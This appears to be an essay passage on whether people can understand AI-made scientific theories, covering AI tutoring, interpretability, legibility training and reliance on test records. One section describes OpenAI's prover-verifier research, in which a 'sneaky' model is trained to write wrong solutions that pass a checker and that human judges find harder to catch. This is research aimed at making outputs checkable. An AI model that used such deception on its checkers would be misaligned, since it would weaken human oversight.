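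The principle applies to AI systems as much as to people. Suppose the only way to work out that the battery's fourth layer has to be three atoms thick is to run a simulation for a month. The AI system would then have no short explanation to withhold. It would know the answer only from running the simulation, which the engineer could run too. Deutsch similarly told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function no computer can evaluate, people would be less able to make predictions but could still understand the laws.

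Irreducibility therefore doesn't by itself put AI systems ahead of people. AI systems could get ahead by finding what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, the aspects of a complicated process that do have shortcuts. Scientists have always looked for these. Wolfram's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* describes science as translating what nature does into a story that people can follow, and he expects the range of such stories to keep growing. But a shortcut that saves a computer a year of work may still be far too long for a person to hold in mind.

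### Theories too large for one person

Deutsch accepts that time sets limits, and told Patel that some problems would take longer to solve than the age of the universe. Learning could also take too long. If one person would need a thousand years to learn the battery's theory, nobody alive will ever understand all of it, even if people can understand each idea in it. A better explanation might greatly shorten that time, much as Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank from 17 million lines of code to 76,000 within a week of its release in November 2026. Otherwise, 25 chemists could divide up the theory and each spend a 40-year career learning one part.

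Scientists already divide knowledge in this way. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes an experiment on short-lived subatomic particles whose published report had 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups of physicists then analysed more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. One group spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data.

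William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the report. They were all experimentalists, so they also depended on theorists to work out what the result meant for physics, and most of the theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does.

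A chemist who relied on 24 colleagues for the rest of the battery's theory would be in a familiar position, but that changes when no human understands one of the parts. Hardwig argued that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, and here only an AI system would have it. One could count the system as the expert at the end of the chain, but people would lose the safeguard of having other human experts check it. Hardwig noted that a layperson can rarely tell whether an expert is biased or dishonest, whereas other experts will find out. Only other AI systems could check this one, and people would have to decide whether to trust those as well.

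Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, raise the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics that they can communicate to one another but not to people. They add that seeking human understanding might then only slow progress, though they still want AI systems to produce explicit theories that scientists can test. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that people might need AI to explain the theories as well as to invent them, a dependency with "no obvious exit".

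With ordinary expertise, a university can train a replacement when a specialist retires, because the specialist's career has shown that a person can learn the subject. But if no human has ever understood a part of a theory, nobody knows whether training would work or how long it would take.

### What would settle the dispute

No experiment could refute Deutsch's view, as he told Patel. If chemists failed to understand a theory for a century, he could say that they might succeed the following year. A series of successes couldn't prove him right either, because the next theory might be one that nobody can understand. His opponents' view is also hard to prove. Vlerick and Boudry say that to prove a problem closed, one would have to show that no possible future science could solve it, and McGinn did not do that.

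Researchers could still learn something about the cases that matter in practice. They could teach an AI-made theory to good students as well as possible, then ask them what it implies in new situations without letting them do the full calculation. If the time students needed to learn to do this grew rapidly from one theory to the next, that would be a reason to expect people to fall behind, whether or not they could catch up in principle. Researchers could also look inside the models. Pierucci and colleagues point out that an experimenter might find an internal pattern, change it and measure the effect on the model's behaviour without knowing what the pattern represents. If many such patterns remained unexplained after years of effort, that would be evidence for McGinn's view, though not proof.

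The battery manufacturer has to act before it knows whether chemists can master the theory. If that takes them 40 years, the first buyers will have scrapped their cars before anyone can explain the fourth layer. For those buyers, the delay is as bad as a permanent limit. For society, a delay is better, because teaching the theory is worth paying for and later chemists may discover dangers that earlier ones missed.

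Even if people eventually understood each theory, the delay could recur with every new one. Suppose that AI systems produce a new theory of batteries every five years and that people always need 40 years to learn one. Separate groups of chemists could study eight theories at once, and people would eventually understand all of them. But whenever a new battery was ready for sale, chemists would still be decades away from understanding the theory behind it.

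## The case for making AI systems teach what they find

How long people lag behind a theory depends partly on how well it is taught. If chemists had to work through the battery's derivation alone, they might need 40 years. An AI system that found the theory in a few weeks could perhaps spend a few more weeks preparing lessons, which might cut the 40 years to four. Some scientists therefore want AI systems that discover something to have to explain it to people as well. Researchers have tried parts of this idea in chess, medicine and quantum optics, with small successes.

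### What the advocates want

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter argues that a discovery is useful only once it becomes a therapy, a material or a policy. To become one, it must pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators, all run by people. He concludes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". He most fears that good discoveries will go unused in a mass of AI output that no institution can read.

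One of Carter's examples counts against the strongest reading of this claim. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, and scientists still don't fully know how it works. Carter points out that metformin came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and that AI-made science may not follow that pattern. But a company could run clinical trials on an AI-made drug too. Doctors must know what a drug treats, how much to give and whom it might harm, and they can know all this without knowing how it works. The battery factory's building instructions are legible in the same limited way. Carter says that legibility is a matter of degree, and a weaker reading of his claim is right, but that reading requires much less than scientific understanding.

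His proposals are more ambitious. He wants AI systems built specifically to explain findings, and new archives where people can question those findings. He also wants a "translation layer" between human and AI science, and tools for tracking how groups of AI scientists change their concepts, so that people notice when the two kinds of science diverge. He doesn't want research to slow down.

Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that could act as a translator. It would explain its own discoveries or those of other systems, answer questions, set exercises and keep track of what the student has grasped. They reason that people learn what a colleague knows by asking questions, not by examining the colleague's neurons. The Teacher AI would have the simulators that physicists use, and would draw diagrams, make animations and invent new examples of the same idea. For the battery, it might let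 the engineer build a two-layer cell in a simulator and ask her to predict what a third layer would do before she runs the program.

Krenn and Champion wrote in early 2026 that they had seen no practical effort to build such a teacher. They also wondered what would motivate scientists whose role had shrunk from explorer to student. The physicist Iulia Georgescu writes in *Science Needs Scientists* that she used to promote AI in research but has become more cautious, partly because she thinks discovering something is different from understanding it.

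In the 1980s, the computer scientist Donald Michie sorted learning programs into three grades. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states in symbols what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner teaches people, who then perform better than if they had studied the data themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI scientists should aim for this highest grade. Its strongest test of a lesson is whether scientists can then solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they could not before. The battery engineer would pass if she could say what a fourth layer four atoms thick would do.

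Krenn and Champion would also use teaching to test the machine. The test is based on de Regt and Dieks's definition of understanding and is related to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. They concede that nobody could use their test on a large scale.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The clearest experiment so far comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

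AlphaZero turns each chess position into thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, *v*, that gives a high weighted sum of the activations when the concept is present. They used AlphaZero's planning to find these weights. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations and picks the best. The researchers took the activations along the best line, *z*⁺, and along a rejected line, *z*⁻, and looked for weights that made *v*·*z*⁺ greater than *v*·*z*⁻ at every step. Among the weights that met this condition, they chose those with the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero and so removes irrelevant detail. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

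This search produces many candidates, including ideas that people already have and quirks of a single position. To find which were teachable, the team used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a pupil. The pupil agreed with the finished program about the best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a given concept. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the pupil played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

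The team then checked for novelty, keeping a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of candidates survived both stages.

The lessons for the grandmasters contained no explanations in words, and nobody told the players what the concepts were. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The first grandmaster improved from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, the second from 4 to 7 out of 12, and the third from 3 to 5 out of 12. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards.

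In one puzzle a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to g5. Black can drive the bishop away by advancing a pawn to h6, and it then retreats to e3. The detour looks like a waste of time, but it draws the pawn forward and exposes Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen and come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

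The experiment is small. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since calculated from their own counts it would be at least 0.3, but the gain would probably still not be due to chance. A more serious problem is that no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so the lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think world champions already look for such moves.

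The grandmasters seem to have gained a skill that nobody could put into words. The researchers described the concepts but warned that their descriptions might miss much of the depth. Stuart would still count this as progress, because he argues in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* that AI can increase practical understanding when it improves people's own skills.

It is less clear that the method would work for the battery. The grandmasters could learn from a few examples because they had spent their lives looking at chess positions, and no engineer has that much experience with eleven-layer cells. The selection process also favoured concepts that a pupil could learn quickly, so we can learn little from the results about the concepts it rejected, which may include the ones people would find hardest.

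Another chess study suggests that the concepts that are hard to teach may matter a great deal. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the program's strength. The deeper layers may still contain the human concepts in a form that is harder to detect. But if they use other concepts, the ones that contribute most to the program's strength are also the hardest to teach.

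### Words for concepts that have no name

People can't easily discuss an idea that has no name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems should therefore share new words. They argue that a long description in ordinary English can't replace a new word because it would be too clumsy to think with. Someone who had to define a house every time would struggle to talk about houseboats. A familiar word can also mislead. If researchers find something in a model that resembles the human idea of sentiment and call it "sentiment", they may stop looking for the differences.

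A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The three researchers added one new word to Gemma, a small open model from Google, and adjusted only that word's numbers, so the model behaved exactly as before when nobody used the word. They wanted the word to stand for what Gemma scores as a good answer, so they had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote in an effusive style when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, and refused to give a recipe when they asked for one that was extremely *not* good. On average, Gemma scored the "good" kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" kind 3.2.

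People learned a little about Gemma's preferences from the new word, and nothing about cooking. But for the battery, a similar word might stand for one of the quantities that have no name in any textbook. The engineer could then ask how that quantity changes when a layer gets thicker, even before she knew exactly what it was.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model to say what its new words meant. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They tried seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers. On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual style to the style of the training examples. The model's longer descriptions moved it 83% of the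 way, so most of them captured what the words did. But the description of one word, which made the model say "like" far more often than usual, achieved only 32%.

Single-word synonyms did much worse. The team had trained a word that produced one-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" as one of that word's synonyms. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request worked on Gemini, a larger Google model, where the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief". So an explanation can pass a test on machines and still be meaningless to a person, and a Teacher AI that practiced its lessons only on other AI systems might produce lessons like this.

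Kim and several of the same researchers would rather involve the person in the conversation from the start. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should help people over many turns while keeping track of what they know and where they are confused. The idea draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks just beyond what they can manage alone. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess tutor whose pupil understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. The tutor would give a new concept a name, such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles that lead the pupil towards it.

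Kim and colleagues admit that this kind of teaching is hard to evaluate because the pupil's replies are part of the method. It may also leave out important things, so they recommend other methods where the stakes are high and a model might be deceptive. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the path of the conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce, and that a fluent account may not match the computation behind the answer. Two engineers could form different ideas about the fourth layer of the same system. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end for other people to criticise, which would at least make such disagreements visible.

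### Reading a discovery out of a medical model

Many scientific AI models take in measurements and put out predictions but cannot hold a conversation, so people who want to learn from them have to look inside. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, built a model called Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. In 2026 the company worked with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, to find out what the predictions relied on. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente had thousands of possible biological markers and wanted to know which deserved expensive laboratory time.

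Blood contains short fragments of DNA released by dying cells. Pleiades, a model with seven billion parameters, learned from the sequences of these fragments and from chemical marks on them called methyl groups. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in these marks, so the team expected them to matter most. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the team used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's activations into simpler components, then traced which ones drove the diagnosis. Nine components had most of the influence on the diagnosis, and all nine closely tracked the length of the fragments.

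The model also treated certain lengths as special, including 167 base pairs, or letters of DNA. Biologists already knew this length as the amount of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools that package it in the cell, plus a short linking piece.

The team then tried to do without Pleiades. They computed seven simple measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They combined these 11 into a single score with a standard statistical formula. They developed the formula on data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

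Given a random patient and a random healthy person, the formula scores the patient higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A formula that used only methyl marks did so 55% of the time, and one that used only estimates of which cells the DNA came from did so 54% of the time. A formula that combined all three kinds of measure reached 84%. The combined formula did no better than guessing on patients with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to respond to brain disease in general.

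This is a good example of what the advocates want. A doctor can't survey seven billion numbers but can read a formula with 11 inputs, and any laboratory with suitable blood samples can test it. The evidence is still thin, because the test included only 25 people and the true figure for fragment length could plausibly lie anywhere from 56 to 95%. Goodfire also warns that looking inside a model shows what drives its predictions, but not whether that factor is part of the disease. If clinics had handled the patients' blood differently, that might also have changed the fragments.

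It is also unclear how much less accurate the simple formula is than the full model. The biotechnology news outlet GEN reports that the full model detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89% success rate, or 97% when combined with protein markers. These figures are based on a different measure from the formula's results, so the two can't be compared directly.

The researchers could recognise this discovery because fragment length was already a human concept. They could measure it and check that the nine components rose and fell with it. If the components had instead followed one of the battery theory's nameless quantities, the researchers would have found nine important components with the same analysis but had no label for them.

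### Designs that people can read

A design may be easier to explain if the program writes it in a readable form from the start. Krenn's group took this approach after its early programs had produced quantum experiments that took weeks to understand. Around 2019 the group's members asked how a machine could help people understand more, and realised they could not say what understanding was. They found an answer in de Regt's work, which ties understanding to seeing consequences without a full calculation. Krenn and Champion recount how this idea led the group to build Theseus, which it introduced in 2021.

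Like the later PyTheus, Theseus represents an experiment as a graph. Each point stands for the path of a photon to a detector. A line between two points stands for a source that can send one photon down each path, and the line's colour stands for the state of those photons. Experimenters count only the runs in which every detector registers exactly one photon. In the graph, such a run is a set of lines that touches every point exactly once.

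Suppose four points, A, B, C and D, have blue lines joining A to B and C to D, and red lines joining A to C and B to D. Only two sets of lines touch every point exactly once, the two blue ones and the two red ones. The detectors will therefore register four blue photons or four red ones, never a mixture. If the sources are properly synchronised, quantum theory says that the photons are in both states at once, so all four are entangled. A reader can now work out that adding green lines from A to D and from B to C creates a third possibility, four green photons. Being able to see such a consequence without calculation is what de Regt and Dieks ask of an intelligible theory.

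Theseus prunes its graphs until they are small enough to read. It once found a way to entangle two-level systems, with a separate signal that shows when the entanglement has succeeded. Krenn's group saw at once why the design worked and extended it to systems with more levels. But the group could not do the same with most of the gravitational-wave detectors, so a notation that makes designs readable in one field may not help much in another.

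A readable graph still describes only one experiment. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), Sören Arlt and his colleagues trained a language model to write a short computer program that generates a family of experiments. Calculating which quantum states a program's experiments would produce is easy, but working backwards from the states to the program is hard. The team therefore generated many random programs, calculated the states, and trained the model to recover the programs from them. Given the first few states in a family, the model tries to write a program that also produces the larger ones.

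Readers of such a program can see what stays the same as the experiment grows and what changes. The team found previously unknown design rules that cover infinitely many cases, and anyone can check a rule by running the program for a larger size. But the method depends on a common pattern within the family. If no rule describes the battery's eleven layers more briefly than a list of them, a program that generates the layers will be no easier to understand than the recipe.

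### Whether legibility costs performance

Carter himself thinks that breakthroughs may require some loss of legibility. In chess, partnerships of people and computers were for a while stronger than either alone, but after AlphaZero a human partner added nothing. He expects AI scientists to do better without people too. If he is right, requiring every result to be easy to follow could rule out the best ones.

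*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, found that training a model only to get grade-school maths problems right made its written solutions harder to check. The researchers tried to fix this with a game. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. The sneaky solutions gave the verifier practice at spotting errors, which forced the helpful prover to write more clearly.

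As training went on, human checkers with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Legibility training therefore helps only if the checkers know which kind of prover is writing. The model also gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training on correct answers alone, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax.

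Later work suggests that the tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged, so it loses no accuracy, and trains a second model to translate the first model's solutions into a form that is easier to check. The paper also suggests that the original tax may have arisen partly because the prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. So far the improvement in legibility is only qualitative, and nobody has tested the translations on people.

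This division of work resembles Carter's plan for systems that explain what other systems discover. It would let the system that designs the battery use any theory and leave the teaching to another program. But a solution that is easy to check can still be hard to understand, and a translator trained on school arithmetic has not had to explain a new concept.

The gravitational-wave team faced the same trade-off when it gave up half of one detector's sensitivity to get a version it could explain. Physicists could learn from the weaker version and still build the original. They would then understand a design similar to their instrument, which is often enough for deciding what to try next. It is less reassuring about safety, because the parts the team removed to simplify the design might be the ones that cause trouble.

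### Explanations that mislead

A simple explanation can be false, and learners may like one that doesn't work. Scientists often use false simplifications, such as the standard formula for an ideal gas, which treats the particles as points that don't attract one another. It works well for the air in a tyre and badly for a gas that is about to turn into a liquid. Physicists can use it safely because they can use better theories to work out where it fails. The battery engineer can't follow the better theory, so she would need the AI system to tell her where its simple account fails, or find out by experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore says that an explanation must be connected to the evidence, model, deduction or experiment that produced the result.

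The learner may also be wrong about how much she has learned. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more research while understanding less. People often believe they understand something more deeply than they do, especially when they have access to someone else who understands it. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists could make the same mistake with AI tools. Scientists might also come to consider only the questions the tools handle well, and believe they had considered every question.

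Some experimental evidence now supports the first worry. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and his colleagues showed people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People were generally overconfident, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. But when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

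Trials of AI in education have had mixed results, and *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) cites several of them. In one, run by Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues in a Turkish high school, students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. They did not realise they had learned less. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In a Harvard physics course, Gregory Kestin and his colleagues found that students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time.

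These results probably differ more because of what the students had to do than because of how good the explanations were. Students learned little when the chatbot did the work and more when they had to do it themselves. That favours Krenn and Champion's plan, which includes exercises and a record of progress, over a system that only provides a clear summary.

All of these experiments used questions that people could already answer, so the researchers could check the results. No human expert could mark the engineer's exercises on the battery, and if the AI system marked them, it could repeat an error from its lessons. The factory could check some of them by experiment instead. It could ask her and some engineers who had no lessons to write down how a dozen altered cells would behave, then build the cells and compare the predictions with the results. If her predictions were clearly more accurate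 than theirs, she would have learned something real about the design.

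## The case for relying on tests instead of explanations

The factory could also test the cells instead of providing the lessons. If enough cells work for long enough, buyers may not care whether any engineer can predict what a fourth layer four atoms thick would do. People already accept many things on this basis, including common medicines, traditional ways of preparing food and, since 2025, weather forecasts made by AI. Those who want to treat AI-made science the same way argue that a good test record is often better evidence than a good explanation.

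### Drugs without a known mechanism

More than 150 million people a year take metformin, the diabetes drug in Carter's example, according to *Controversial effects of metformin on human physiology and pathophysiology*. Doctors know that it lowers the amount of sugar the liver releases, and they continue to prescribe it while biologists disagree about how it does so. *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control* (Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from human blood chemistry and genetically altered male mice to trace several of its effects to the gut, where the drug blocks part of the energy supply of the cells lining the small intestine. *Low-dose metformin in the brain* reviews a different mechanism, in the brain.

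*From Current Therapeutics to Multitarget Ligands* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved metformin in December 1994. US law did not require anyone to settle the argument over how the drug works before approval. Since 1962, a company has had to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug works, meaning evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. It must also show that the drug is safe for its intended use. A well-controlled trial compares the drug with a placebo or another treatment, measures an outcome defined beforehand, and limits bias, usually by assigning patients to groups at random and concealing who received which treatment. A company that doesn't know how its drug works can still sell it, but must state on the label that the mechanism is unknown.

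Random assignment lets a trial test whether a drug works even if nobody knows how it works. It makes the two groups similar on average in every respect, including those nobody has thought of. If the treated patients then do better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause.

For decades the FDA usually asked for two such trials. Under the conventional statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in both of two independent trials. Congress confirmed in 1997 that one trial can be enough if other evidence supports it.

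Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report* that it is more important to check that a medical AI system is accurate for a particular use than to require that it be explainable. He noted that doctors used aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that they still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. His stronger point was that theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, and that some treatments that made good sense in theory have harmed patients.

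Two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, are an example of what he had in mind. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that these drugs suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 755 such patients one of the drugs and 743 a placebo. Within about ten months, 63 of the patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of those on the placebo. Even if the right explanation would have warned the doctors, they learned from the trial that theirs was wrong.

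### Craft knowledge

People relied on unexplained procedures long before anyone ran a controlled trial. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made one such procedure famous: the preparation of cassava, a starchy root that feeds many people in the tropics. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints his account. Bitter varieties release cyanide when eaten. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid into a drink, and let the solids sit for two more days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

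Henrich imagines a cook who tries to simplify the recipe. She finds that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. Her family eats well for years, but then some of them may develop swollen necks, nerve damage or paralysed legs. She would have done better to copy her elders' whole recipe without asking the reason for each step.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the cooks copy blindly. The laborious early steps remove most of the cyanide, and their benefit is obvious because they keep the food from tasting bitter and making people sick. The last step takes patience but little work. Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich used, told them that the wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. So the cooks may have had a reason for every step, though their reason for the last one was unrelated to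 the poison it removed.

Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested the general idea in an experiment published in 2019. They gave French university students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts to place the weights so that the wheel would roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. On average, the final wheels took about 29 seconds for the first students in the chains and about 25 for the fifth. The best possible wheel would have taken about 23.

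After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved even though the wheels had.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the hub and where the centre of mass lies, and most of the useful theories covered only one of these factors. Students who inherited such a theory understood that factor better and the other one worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of designs. This counts against giving the battery engineer a simple but partial account of her cell, since it might draw her attention away from what it leaves out.

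Critics have questioned the test of understanding. One of its three answers, that there was "no difference" between two wheels, was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* argues that students may have expected each answer to be right equally often, and so lost about a third of their points by choosing that one. A group in Lyon built a similar wheel, removed the "no difference" option, used a longer test and found that understanding rose along with speed. Olivier Morin made a milder objection in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, where he pointed out that the students hadn't moved the weights at random and that even imperfect understanding counts as understanding.

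Evidence from outside the laboratory is similarly mixed. Researchers asked skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, about trade-offs in bow design and compared their answers with engineering results. The makers knew something about their bows, but *Cultural evolution* (2021) sums up the finding as sophisticated technology without "complete causal understanding".

Craft traditions probably make trial and error look safer than it is, because the recipes that survive are the ones that didn't kill their users. These traditions also tend to change a little at a time, so a mistake usually affects only a few people, and the old method is still available. The battery, by contrast, introduces eleven new layers at once and has no older version to return to.

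### Weather forecasts without equations

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used an AI system, AIFS, in its daily operations since February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. The physics-based model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AIFS instead learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over six hours, and it repeats that step to forecast further ahead. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate than the physics-based model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

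Anyone can check such a forecast against the weather. AIFS runs four times a day, so it produces about 120 global forecasts a month, and forecasters can compare each one with measured temperatures, pressures and winds. They don't need to know which of its internal numbers, if any, represents a cold front. If its scores get worse, they will notice within days and can go back to the older model.

Weather forecasting is close to an ideal case for relying on performance. People soon find out whether a forecast was right, the tests cost almost nothing, and users can tolerate many small errors. It also depends on human theory more than it seems to. AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that the physics-based model helps produce, and the people who read its maps understand weather well enough to distrust an absurd one.

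### Reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain the process. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed it in the 1970s. It fits ordinary perception well, since people with good eyesight are justified in believing there is a cup on the table even if they know nothing about the retina.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computers in 2018 and called it computational reliabilism. They accepted that nobody can survey all the steps of a large simulation, but argued that people may still believe its results if it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives correct ones. They listed four kinds of evidence for reliability. Programmers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its output matches the world. Researchers can vary the assumptions and see whether the result holds.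 They can also look at the record of similar simulations. Experts can judge whether the model and its results make sense.

Durán later applied the view to machine learning. He and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in believing the output of an opaque medical algorithm, but that this alone doesn't justify acting on it. A reliable program may correctly predict that an operation would add a year to a patient's life, and the patient may still not want the operation.

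For the battery, much of the evidence Durán and Formanek describe would be hard to get. Experts who don't understand the model's theory can't judge whether the model makes sense or tell which assumptions to vary. The manufacturer would have to rely mostly on comparing predictions with real cells, and on the system's record.

It is also unclear which track record counts. Suppose that the AI system has designed 200 batteries using known chemistry, and 199 of them worked. The new cell relies on a new theory. The system has a 99.5% success rate in designing batteries but no record of using this theory. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any process belongs to many types, some more reliable than others, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing among them. Chemists who understood the theory could judge whether the new cell resembles the old ones in the ways that matter.

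### How much a perfect record proves

Even when the right record is clear, it supports only a limited claim, and the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose that each cell has the same unknown probability *p* of failing in its first year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* cells all survive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that fits a perfect record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

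(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound and call this shortcut the rule of three.

If the factory's hundred cells all survive a year, the bound is 3%. If the manufacturer then sold a million cells, its tests would not have ruled out 30,000 failures in the first year. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, it would have to run three million cells for a year without losing any.

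For a machine that runs continuously, the same reasoning applies to hours. With a constant failure rate of *r* per hour, the chance of running *T* hours without a failure is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *T* is about 3/*r*. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software whose failure could kill people, for which engineers often allow no more than one failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing, the engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one unit about 340,000 years, or 10,000 units running side by side 34 years. If a unit failed, the engineers would need more time, and if they repaired the software, the earlier hours would count for less because they came from a different program.

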